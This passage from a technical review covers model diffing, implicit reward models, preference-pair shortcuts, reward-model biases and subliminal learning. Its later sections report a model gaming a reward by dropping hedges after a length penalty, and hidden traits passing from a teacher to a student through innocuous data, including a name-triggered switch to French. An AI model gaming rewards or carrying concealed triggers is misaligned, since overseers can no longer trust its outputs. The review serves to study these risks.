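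Yang and colleagues avoid the sum by using only the probability of one special token, which the model never normally uses, immediately after the answer ends. The reference model gives this token a probability below $e^{-20}$ whatever the answer, which also makes $\log Z$ almost zero. They then train the model so that the token's scaled log-ratio is 1 after a right solution and 0 after a wrong one. The score can't build up with length because it covers a single token. But it requires training on solutions known to be right or wrong, so it can't measure how two existing models already differ.

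### Rare tokens and mixture weighting

Ratios also exaggerate changes in tokens that both models would almost never produce. If one model gives a token a probability of $10^{-12}$ and the other gives it $10^{-8}$, the log-ratio is $\log 10^4 \approx 9.2$. A token that rises from 20% to 60% has a log-ratio of only 1.1, though that change affects what users see far more. When a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens is ranked by log-ratio, the first ones can therefore be tokens that users would almost never see.

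Christian and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, $p$ and $q$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p)$$

This mixture weighting reduces the junk token's score from 9.2 to about $5\times10^{-8}$, while the other token scores 0.44.

They checked the formula on a model with a known change. They fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 2 2B to answer questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". They then compared it with the original on nine prompts not used in training, using eight candidate scores. When the chat format matched the one used in training, mixture weighting and three other scores ranked all ten words in the top ten. When the format didn't match, mixture weighting tied for best with a score that weights by the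 tuned model's probability alone. They chose mixture weighting because swapping the two models only reverses the ranking.

The check was easy because the tuned model answered every test prompt with one of the ten words. A subtler change might leave the relevant words too unlikely to get much weight. Mixture weighting would therefore discard most of the rare tokens that may explain why *Diff Mining* did well on diluted training data. The weighted score is also not the reward in the derivation, so training the first model on it would not produce the second.

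### "Freedom", "Love" and bold type

Christian and colleagues applied the weighted score to chat versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3, again asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. A positive score means that Llama favours the token. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B against three sizes of Gemma:

| Gemma model | "Freedom" | "Love" | Two asterisks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.504 | −0.386 | −0.506 |
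| 9B | 0.830 | −0.620 | −0.007 |
| 27B | 1.294 | −0.644 | −0.001 |

"Freedom" ranked first out of 85,517 tokens in all three comparisons. With the smallest Gemma, however, "Love" was only second from last. The last token was the two asterisks that begin bold text in Markdown. It had the largest difference between the two models in absolute terms, so anyone who interpreted the implicit reward mechanically would conclude that Llama's strongest value is a dislike of bold text.

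In comparisons using the larger Gemma models, the asterisks almost disappeared, so the formatting habit seems particular to one small model. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama with a Gemma, and the gap generally grew with model size, so the difference between the two words seems to extend across both model families.

A preference for one word doesn't establish a value. Some top tokens are fragments, such as "Har", which could begin "Harmony", and "Friend" ranks sixth on Llama's side in the comparison with the smallest Gemma. Christian and colleagues therefore also used a psychologists' dictionary of words about agency (individual achievement, such as "success") and communion (relationships, such as "family"). Across 27 positive prompts, Llama ranked agency nouns higher than Gemma did, and communion nouns lower. When the researchers asked for the worst thing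 instead, the pattern reversed. This is a useful control, because a model that simply produced "freedom" more readily would have ranked it higher in both cases. The pretrained versions showed the same pattern, so chat training can't be its only source.

### The same preference data on different base models

These differences carry over into explicit reward models, which developers build from language models and train on people's preferences. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models. On positive prompts, those based on Llama ranked agency words higher than those based on Gemma did, while the Gemma group ranked communion words higher. But even the Llama group had more communion words than agency words among its ten highest-scoring tokens, 3.67 against 2.33 on average.

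The ten models came from several developers, so their training data could have differed too. To remove that confound, the team trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings and preference pairs. On one dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed until about a third of the way through training, and never closed. The two models moved towards each other. Gemma's reward model raised its score for "choice" and lowered it for "neighbors", while Llama's raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "decision".

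When the team trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models shrank with more data and was small at about 100,000 pairs. But a reward model based on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and its gap with the Llama model persisted at the largest amount of data. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That developer used a method that preserves the original model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its biases.

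A reward model's scores depend on both its preference data and the base model it was trained from. A high score for "freedom" may therefore not reflect the preferences of the people who ranked the answers. Training a second base model on the same data would test whether it does, although a high score from both reward models could still come from something the base models share.

### Why implicit reward models generalise worse

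Developers can also train a language model so that its own log-ratio ranks answers correctly. Direct preference optimisation does this with pairs of answers to the same prompt, where $Z(x)$ cancels. The result is an implicit reward model. An explicit one instead computes

$$r(x,y) = u\cdot h(x,y)$$

where $h(x,y)$ is the model's activation after reading the prompt and the answer, and $u$ is a learned vector. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss:

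$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Razin and colleagues prove that implicit models can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, which contradicts one proposed explanation for their weakness. A model can rank right answers above wrong ones by a margin $\delta$ while its probability of giving a right answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so a probability that started near zero can stay near zero. They confirmed this with a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point in a network once and returning to the start. The implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, but it produced no valid routes.

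Their own explanation is that implicit models learn about particular tokens. The clearest case has answers of one token and activations that stay fixed during training. A language model scores each possible next token $v$ as $U_v\cdot h(x)$, where $U_v$ is a list of weights specific to that token. For a training pair,

$$\log\pi(y^+|x) - \log\pi(y^-|x) = (U_{y^+} - U_{y^-})\cdot h(x)$$

so training changes the weights for those two tokens and no others. If the model learns to prefer "yes" to "no", the weights for "sure" and "nope" stay where they were. The two new words get equal implicit rewards, and accuracy on unseen answers stays at 50%, which is chance. In an explicit model, the same training step moves $u$ by a multiple of

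$$h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-)$$

If the activation for "sure" resembles the one for "yes", its reward rises too.

With longer answers, an implicit model can do worse than chance at ranking paraphrases. Probabilities must add up to 1, so making one wording more likely makes others less likely, and a paraphrase often loses the most. Razin and colleagues trained small models to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree, using four hand-written examples of each. Explicit and implicit models both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%, meaning they almost always preferred the answer that disagreed.

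The gap was smaller with ordinary training data. The team trained both kinds of reward model on general chat or maths, starting from six language models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights. In the table, "new wording" means paraphrases and translations for the chat models, and a different set of answers for the maths models.

| Training data | Test | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
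| Chat | Same kind of data | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | New wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Same kind of data | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | New wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Implicit models did better when the subject changed from chat to maths and code, and the theory doesn't explain why. So although they are clearly weaker with new wording, "generalise worse" is too broad a summary. The subtraction doesn't seem to cause the gap, which remained when the team scored answers without subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities.

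A newer benchmark gives a similar result for two public models built on the same 8-billion-weight Llama. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses prompts that each call for one of four styles of answer, such as a terse legal definition or a chatty explanation for teenagers. The explicit reward model, Tulu 3 8B RM, scored the fitting answer higher in 62.7% of pairs and highest of four answers 39.3% of the time. The figures for the model trained with direct preference optimisation were 55.4% and 31.1%, not far above the 50% and 25% expected from guessing. Explicit reward models also have style biases, so they are only relatively better at detecting meaning.

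In model diffing, a high implicit reward for kind answers may actually be a reward for the phrases that expressed kindness in the training data. Scoring paraphrases of the same answers is an easy way to check.

### Where in an answer the models differ

The tokens that contribute to an implicit reward also show what it consists of. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a chat model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the pretrained model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's choice. For Llama 2 7B, the choice was also the pretrained model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. In three pairs of models, 5% to 7% of tokens ranked lower than third. Many of these were stylistic words such as "However" and "Thank", or words from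 refusals and safety warnings. The models' choices also differed less later in an answer.

Lin and colleagues took this as support for the view that chat training is "superficial" and mainly teaches a style. But their method favours that conclusion, because the pretrained model is always given the chat model's answer so far. Once that answer begins "Thank you for asking! The", most of the difference between the two models is already in the text. The position of a difference is also a poor guide to its importance. A single token such as "cannot" may decide whether a user gets instructions for something dangerous.

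Later studies found changes in similar places. *Nudging* (2024) found that pretrained and chat models disagree more often where the pretrained model is uncertain. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) compared a large reasoning model with a small chat model and found that they differed mostly on words that mark a way of thinking, often at the start of a sentence. This comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training because the two models also differ greatly in size.

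Recent work on reinforcement learning also finds that the changes are concentrated. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the 5% of tokens in maths answers where the model was most uncertain accounted for 49.9% of the total change in log-probability, so a few tokens can dominate an implicit reward. Across all tokens, the model's uncertainty and the size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.95. Some of that correlation is arithmetic, since a token that already has a probability of 99% can gain at most 0.01 in log-probability.

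*Sparse but Critical* tested whether such tokens matter. For Qwen2.5-32B, the predictions of the pretrained and trained models were nearly identical at more than 98% of positions under one reinforcement learning recipe, and at more than 83% under a less restrictive one. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and rose slightly at the end. The team then let the pretrained model write solutions to AIME problems, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two disagreed strongly. With the first recipe, accuracy rose from 8% to 25%, matching the trained model, after replacing under 4% of tokens, or about 38 per solution. With the second, replacing 7.8% of tokens raised accuracy from 8% to 44%. Inserting a similar share of the pretrained model's tokens into the trained model's solutions removed the gains.

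These few tokens therefore account for the improvement in maths, so calling them stylistic would be a mistake. Yet many of the replaced tokens looked interchangeable with the originals to a human reader. Even "the" was among the most common words at positions where the models' predictions differed, although their predictions of it matched almost everywhere else. Lin and colleagues relied on a list of shifted words, which can't distinguish a stylistic "However" from one that makes the model revisit a wrong step.

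The type of training also affects what changes. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the 2023 method on reasoning tasks. Supervised fine-tuning shifted many words related to formatting and description, while GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, shifted fewer words, mostly reasoning terms. *Sparse but Critical* also found much broader changes after supervised fine-tuning.

Chat training changes style a great deal. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had pretrained and chat models continue the same human-written openings, and kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, flagged 98.5% of the chat models' texts and 9.2% of the pretrained models'. Differences in openings or length don't explain the gap, since both were matched. Detectors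 are probably trained mainly on chatbot text, so the figures measure how recognisable the chat style is rather than how much of the total change from chat training is stylistic.

Reinforcement learning can keep a model close to what the base model would have written, but it doesn't always. In *Sparse but Critical*, the trained model's first choice at the changed positions was among the pretrained model's top three more than 80% of the time. On 30 hard maths problems, the method introduced in *Rebellious Student* (2026) made tokens that the base model gave a probability below 0.1% the new first choice more than ten times as often as the methods it was compared with. For a model trained this way, a very large log-ratio on a rare token could be a real effect of training, so researchers would need to check whether the tuned model now produces that token before dismissing the ratio as junk.

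## Differences between preferred and rejected answers

When developers train a chat model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the subtraction happens in the training data. Whatever the two answers share cancels out, and the model learns from their differences. If the preferred answers are usually both longer and kinder, the pairs don't show which property the developer wanted.

### How a pair teaches a difference

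In direct preference optimisation (DPO), if $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, each training step moves the weights by a multiple of

$$\sigma(r^- - r^+)\,\big(\nabla r^+ - \nabla r^-\big)$$

The first factor is large while the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks towards zero once the model ranks it correctly. The second factor is a difference of gradients, so a property that affects both rewards equally cancels out.

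Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no properties of the answer, and all the weights start at zero. In the first step, each property's weight grows in proportion to how much more often the preferred answers have it. Say a developer picks the preferred answers for correctness. In 100 pairs, only the preferred answer is correct in 50 and only the rejected one in 10, a net count of 40. Only the preferred answer contains bold type in 80 pairs, and only the rejected one in 5, a net count of 75. The weight for bold type grows almost twice as much as the weight for correctness. Once bold type alone ranks most pairs correctly, the first factor shrinks for those pairs, so they change the weight for correctness less.

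Real models don't work from a list of properties, and they learn some properties more easily than others. But the example shows why training tends to favor the most consistent difference between preferred and rejected answers, whatever the developer meant to teach.

### Weak answers can improve a stronger model

If a model learns from the difference between two answers, neither has to be good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training on pairs of weak answers can improve a model beyond the quality of the better answer in each pair, even when imitating that answer would make the model worse.

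They first tested this with a "quality" that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model, on answers with fixed numbers of headings:

| Training | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Imitation | 9 headings | – | 24.6 |
| Imitation | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
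| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings lowered the number of headings it wrote, because it already wrote more than three. Training it to prefer three headings to two raised the number to 81, and the model made nearly every word a heading. The last two rows rule out a general effect of DPO. The pairs taught the model to use more headings but didn't show it when to stop, and a difference of a single heading was enough to ruin the answers.

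The effect on general ability was smaller but in the same direction. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Training it to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model raised the average to 64.3, and reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2.

In the main experiment, the team trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. For each prompt, they marked the answer from Qwen 2.5 3B as preferred and the answer from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected, without checking which was better. Training on these pairs raised the model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which used much larger models and about $10,000 worth of ranking by GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0. Qwen 2.5 3B itself scored only 57.5.

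More than a third of the total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers and the score rose from 12.2 to 36.1. Longer answers probably don't explain this rise, because the benchmark corrects for length and the preferred training answers were shorter on average (709 tokens) than the rejected ones (777). Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 31.2% to 42.6%. Part of that increase may come from a habit of working through problems rather than new mathematical ability, since in some pairs that Geng and colleagues read, the larger model showed its reasoning while the smaller one gave only the answer.

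They also prove a simplified version of the hypothesis, in which each model is a direction and its accuracy depends on its cosine with the true direction $\theta^*$. On average, training moves the student along

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}, \qquad v\cdot\theta^* = \alpha_c - \alpha_r$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the models behind the preferred and rejected answers, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are their cosines with $\theta^*$. If these are 0.3 and 0.1, the step has a component of 0.2 in the right direction, even for a student whose own cosine is 0.8. The rest of $v$ consists of every other way in which the two models differ. The proof requires that this remainder not reinforce the student's existing errors too much. That is true of most pairs of models in a space with many dimensions, where unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular.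 Whether it is true of two particular language models, with their own habits of length and layout, is an empirical question.

Training Tülu to prefer the answers of a 72B Qwen model to those of the 32B or 14B version made it worse. Even the most successful pairs lowered its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu also learned this weakness from the pairs, because Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B. But the score also fell with their Llama pairs, to 82.0, even though the larger Llama resists jailbreaks better than the smaller one. It fell to 79.1 with the original Tülu data, so the prompts that all these datasets share may be partly responsible.

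### Correctness is only part of the difference

When training models on maths, developers usually pair a preferred solution that has the right answer with a rejected one that has a wrong answer, and assume that the model learns correctness. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decomposing the Delta* by training an 8B reasoning model on the same 3,500 problems with all four combinations of right and wrong solutions as the preferred and rejected answers. The model scored about 71.1% on maths before this training. Preferring right solutions to wrong ones raised the score to 73.0%, but every other combination also raised it, to at least 71.9%, including preferring wrong solutions to right ones.

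Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns is the quality of the reasoning, such as whether each step follows from the last. This conclusion can't easily explain the reversed pairs, because solutions with wrong answers probably contain worse reasoning on average. Some of the gain may come from training on this kind of text, whichever solution the developer prefers. The gaps between the four combinations are also small, so their order could be partly due to chance.

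### When style reveals the source

Choosing the preferred answer by which model wrote it saves the cost of ranking, but it makes every habit of the two models a possible clue to the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how good a clue each habit is. If the model behind the preferred answers shows a habit in a share $p_c$ of its answers, and the other model in a share $p_r$, the habit alone identifies the preferred answer with accuracy

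$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone predict the label with 80% accuracy. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't lower this figure. An average over the whole dataset can also hide such a difference. If the larger model uses more bullet points than the smaller one in maths but fewer in coding, their overall shares may be equal even though bullet points still predict the label within each subject.

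To test this, the team took a preference dataset in which an AI judge had ranked answers from many models, and replaced those answers with ones from a single pair of models. They trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, the small model the dataset was designed for, on each version. The last column shows the change in the model's average score on four benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Preferred answers from | Rejected answers from | Preferred answer longer | Median difference in characters | Change in score |
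|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many models | Many models | 55% | 64 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 0.6B | 82% | 510 | +0.46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 723 | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 1B | 44% | −8 | −0.44 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 0 | −0.88 |

Length can't be the main cause of the poor results, because the OLMo pairs barely differ in length and did no better than the others. The training also divided each log-ratio by the answer's length, which makes length less useful as a shortcut.

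Formatting is a stronger candidate. For answers to school maths problems, Curci and colleagues recorded 11 features, such as bold text, numbered lists and the symbols that mark the final answer. They trained a simple classifier to separate preferred from rejected answers using only these features. It scored 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, on a measure where 50% is chance. During DPO, the models also learned to rank single-source pairs about 27% more accurately than the judged pairs, yet improved less on benchmarks. This is what we would expect if the models had learned a shortcut. A large gap in quality would also make pairs easy to rank, but it should have led to better benchmark scores.

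The evidence is still indirect because the team didn't remove the formatting and retrain. Instead, they drew answers from nine models so that no single model's habits would always match the label. The average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for one Qwen model, from 0.15 to 0.54 for another and from 0.82 to 2.00 for a Gemma model, but it didn't rise for a Mistral model. The three models that improved still fell well short of the results with judged data.

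These findings conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who also trained a larger OLMo model on answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B and matched the results from its original preference data. The two teams used different models to generate answers, and Curci and colleagues mostly trained models that had already finished their chat training. Both results are compatible with the same mechanism, in which paired models differ in both quality and habits, and the balance of these differences depends on the pair.

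Using an AI judge doesn't remove the problem. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best pairs, it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer, probably because the judge favoured length. Some developers filter out pairs whose lengths differ too much. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes dropping every pair in which one answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This limits the size of the difference, but length would still predict the label perfectly if the preferred answer were 20% longer in every remaining pair.

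### Biases in reward models

Explicit reward models learn from the same kind of pairs, so they can learn the same shortcuts. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) finds that even in comparisons of medical answers, where style should matter little, the preferred answers were systematically longer but no safer.

One way to measure such a bias is to check whether a reward model does worse when the better answer has less of some surface feature. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, did this for FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3. It ranked 95.1% of pairs correctly when the better answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. For exclamation marks, the figures were 90.8% when the better answer had more of them and 71.1% when it had fewer. Pairs whose better answer is shorter may be harder to rank. But a reward model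 with 70 billion weights scored 96.7% when the better answer was longer and 95.7% when it was shorter, so difficulty is probably not the whole explanation.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a current leaderboard, and found several biases in all of them:

- Length. An older model favoured long answers to maths problems. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, had the opposite one and often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.
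- Confidence. Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty.
- Position. Moving the correct answer within a list of options changed the results by 2% to 28%.
- Agreement. On questions that the reward models could otherwise answer, they sided with a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time.
- Familiar style. Rewards correlated with how typical an answer was of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

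"Length bias" therefore has no fixed direction. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also finds that ordinary reward models penalise long maths answers. The direction can differ between tasks even for a single model. One that Fein and colleagues describe as overcorrected in maths still tended to give longer answers higher rewards on a general benchmark, with a correlation of 0.267. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, since a longer answer to an open question is often more complete.

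The bias towards agreement can persist even when the labels are based on written principles that discourage it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model chose between answers, guided by the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. That document discourages sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to Gemma's choices gave sycophancy a positive weight. Unlike most reward models, this one scores a list of named behaviours, so a developer can see the weight for sycophancy and require it to be zero or less.

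### What corrections achieve

Subtracting a penalty for length is the simplest correction, and it is easy to overdo. Shinoda and colleagues compared corrections on a benchmark with an easy part, where the better answer also has the more polished style, and a hard part, where the worse answer does. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on both. These are the results for FsfairX:

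| Correction | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Fitted length correction | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| Editing selected neurons | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

The fitted correction estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the estimate. It reversed the bias but left the overall score unchanged, so its effect can't be seen from the overall score alone. The last row is the team's own method, which fixes the activations of neurons that track five surface features. The team recommends it because it avoids trade-offs, but for this model it does so mainly by changing very little. The fixed penalty gave the best overall score.

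Fein and colleagues correct the activations instead. They compute a difference-in-means vector between long and short correct answers and remove the part of the final activation that lies along it. On everyday prompts, this cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04. Accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to maths problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method also reduced the penalty for uncertainty. It failed for sycophancy, because removing the direction for agreement made the reward models side less often with users who were right as well as those who were wrong.

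A correction can also look successful when tested on existing answers but fail when used to train a model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with a length penalty. Its answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The penalty caused the changes in confidence and accuracy, since the same training without it left both at their original levels.

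Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as the model exploiting a second bias after losing the first. Cutting hedges improves the score in two ways, because reward models favour confident answers and hedges take up words. Some of the drop in accuracy may have a simpler explanation, which is that a model under pressure to be brief also leaves out reasoning that helps it find the answer. Either way, a test of length alone would have counted the correction as a success. The team proves that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a real correction from one that shifts the bias or overshoots, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Distinguishing them requires using the corrected reward to train a model or select answers, then measuring other properties as well as the targeted one. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence of this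 kind.

### The SimPO case

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used model diffing to study these problems in a popular fine-tune of Gemma 2 9B's chat version. SimPO's developers made the fine-tune with their method, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. It scored higher than its parent on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and Boughorbel and colleagues asked what had improved.

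The leaderboard offers a correction called style control. Ordinary scores come from a model in which the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores. Style control adds terms for differences in length and formatting:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + w\cdot(z_A - z_B)\big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores, $z_A$ and $z_B$ describe the style of the two answers, and $w$ is the weight on each style feature, estimated from the votes. With style control, SimPO's overall lead over its parent fell from 20 points to 15. Its lead in coding fell from 19 points to 6, and in maths it went from 10 points ahead to 12 behind.

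Three quarters of SimPO's overall lead remained after style control, although Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that its gains may be largely superficial. The leads are small. On the leaderboard's scale, a 20-point lead corresponds to winning about 52.9% of comparisons and a 15-point lead to about 52.2%. The maths deficit is the most striking result, but it could be partly noise because the scores come without margins of error. Style control doesn't adjust for style that its features don't measure, such as a warmer tone, and it can remove real quality if better answers need more steps or more structure.

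Boughorbel and colleagues then compared SimPO with its parent using a BatchTopK crosscoder and found no latents unique to either model. They think SimPO may have changed surface preferences without creating new concepts. That is plausible, but such crosscoders favour shared concepts and can miss small changes. The team next used a separate crosscoder to compare each model with the pretrained Gemma, and found 92 latents unique to SimPO and 113 unique to its parent. A language model sorted these latents into classes, and the study reports changes in each class's share, including rises of 32.8% for safety and 43.8% for linguistic abilities.

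The study gives only percentages for the classes, but the counts can be calculated because each percentage matches a whole number of latents out of 112 for the parent or 89 for SimPO. The safety class has 18 of the parent's 112 latents (16.07%) and 19 of SimPO's 89 (21.35%).

| Class | Parent | SimPO | Published change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
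| Information processing | 19 | 16 | +6.0% |
| Format and structure | 12 | 10 | +4.9% |
| User interaction | 16 | 11 | −13.5% |
| Specialised capabilities | 32 | 21 | −17.4% |
| Error handling | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |

The large rises in safety and linguistic abilities each involve one extra latent, and most of the increase in their shares comes from SimPO's smaller total. For the same reason, information processing's share rose by 6.0% even though its count fell from 19 to 16. The largest percentage changes in the study are based on even fewer latents. The 151.7% rise in instruction following is a change from two latents to four, and the 68.5% fall in hallucination detection is a change from four to one.

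Assuming the latents are independent samples, none of the seven classes differs between the models by more than one standard error. The number of latents is also a poor measure of ability, since a crosscoder may split one concept into several latents in one run and fewer in another. Boughorbel and colleagues repeated the analysis on a DPO version of the same parent and concluded that DPO leads to less focus on safety than SimPO. The same calculation gives 16 safety latents for the DPO version, 18 for the parent and 19 for SimPO. Training a second crosscoder on the parent with a new random seed would show whether the count changes by that much when the model stays the same.

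## Traits inherited from the model that wrote the training data

Preference pairs can teach a model the habits of whichever models wrote the answers. Ordinary fine-tuning carries a similar risk, because developers often train one model (the student) to imitate text from another (the teacher). The student can pick up traits of the teacher that the text never mentions, even when the text looks harmless on inspection.

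### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues described the clearest case in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They told a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the lists. The fine-tuned copy then preferred owls too.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the experiment with cats:

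1. A chat model with the system prompt "You love cats." continues lists of numbers.
2. The researchers discard any answer that refers to cats.
3. They fine-tune the original model, without the cat prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They ask this student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and count how often it names cats.

A control student trains on numbers that the same model wrote under a neutral prompt. Both students' training data has the same format and size, so a difference between the students must come from the cat prompt's effect on the numbers. The Activation Difference Lens can recover the cat preference from the activations of a student trained on the cat-prompted numbers.

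Other kinds of text work too. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) got animal preferences to transfer through ten kinds of data, including lists of minerals and summaries of news stories. The strength varied a lot. After training on summaries, students of the whale teacher named whales nearly every time, while students of the giraffe teacher showed no preference for giraffes. When a teacher told to love lions was asked for human names, "Lionel" and "Leo" made up about 14% of the names left after a simple filter. The team removed them with a second filter that used GPT-4.1 to look for subtle references.

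More complicated traits can transfer as well. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters, then fine-tuned a student on its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on number lists the teacher wrote answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names.

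### Why one training step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that a small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, if both started from the same weights. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the argument. Suppose that fine-tuning has moved the teacher's weights from $\theta_0$ by $\Delta\theta_T$. For a small move, its outputs on any set of prompts change by about $J\Delta\theta_T$, where the matrix $J$ lists how fast each output changes with each weight. The student is still at $\theta_0$, so this change is exactly the error that its training tries to reduce. One step of gradient descent gives

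$$\delta\theta_S \propto J^\top J\,\Delta\theta_T$$

and the overlap between the student's step and the teacher's move is

$$\Delta\theta_T\cdot\delta\theta_S \propto \|J\Delta\theta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap is zero only if the teacher's outputs on those prompts have not changed at all, and this holds whatever the prompts are about.

In a toy example, a model has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, that both start at 0. The numbers it writes depend on $w_1 + w_2$, and its preference for cats is $w_2$. Training the teacher to prefer cats moves it to (0, 1), which also raises $w_1 + w_2$ by 1 and so changes the numbers it writes. A student that starts at (0, 0) and trains only on those numbers raises both weights equally and ends at (0.5, 0.5), with half the teacher's preference for cats.

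However, the guarantee covers only the weights, not the trait. If fondness for cats were $w_2 - 2w_1$, the same two moves would give the teacher a score of 1 and the student −0.5.

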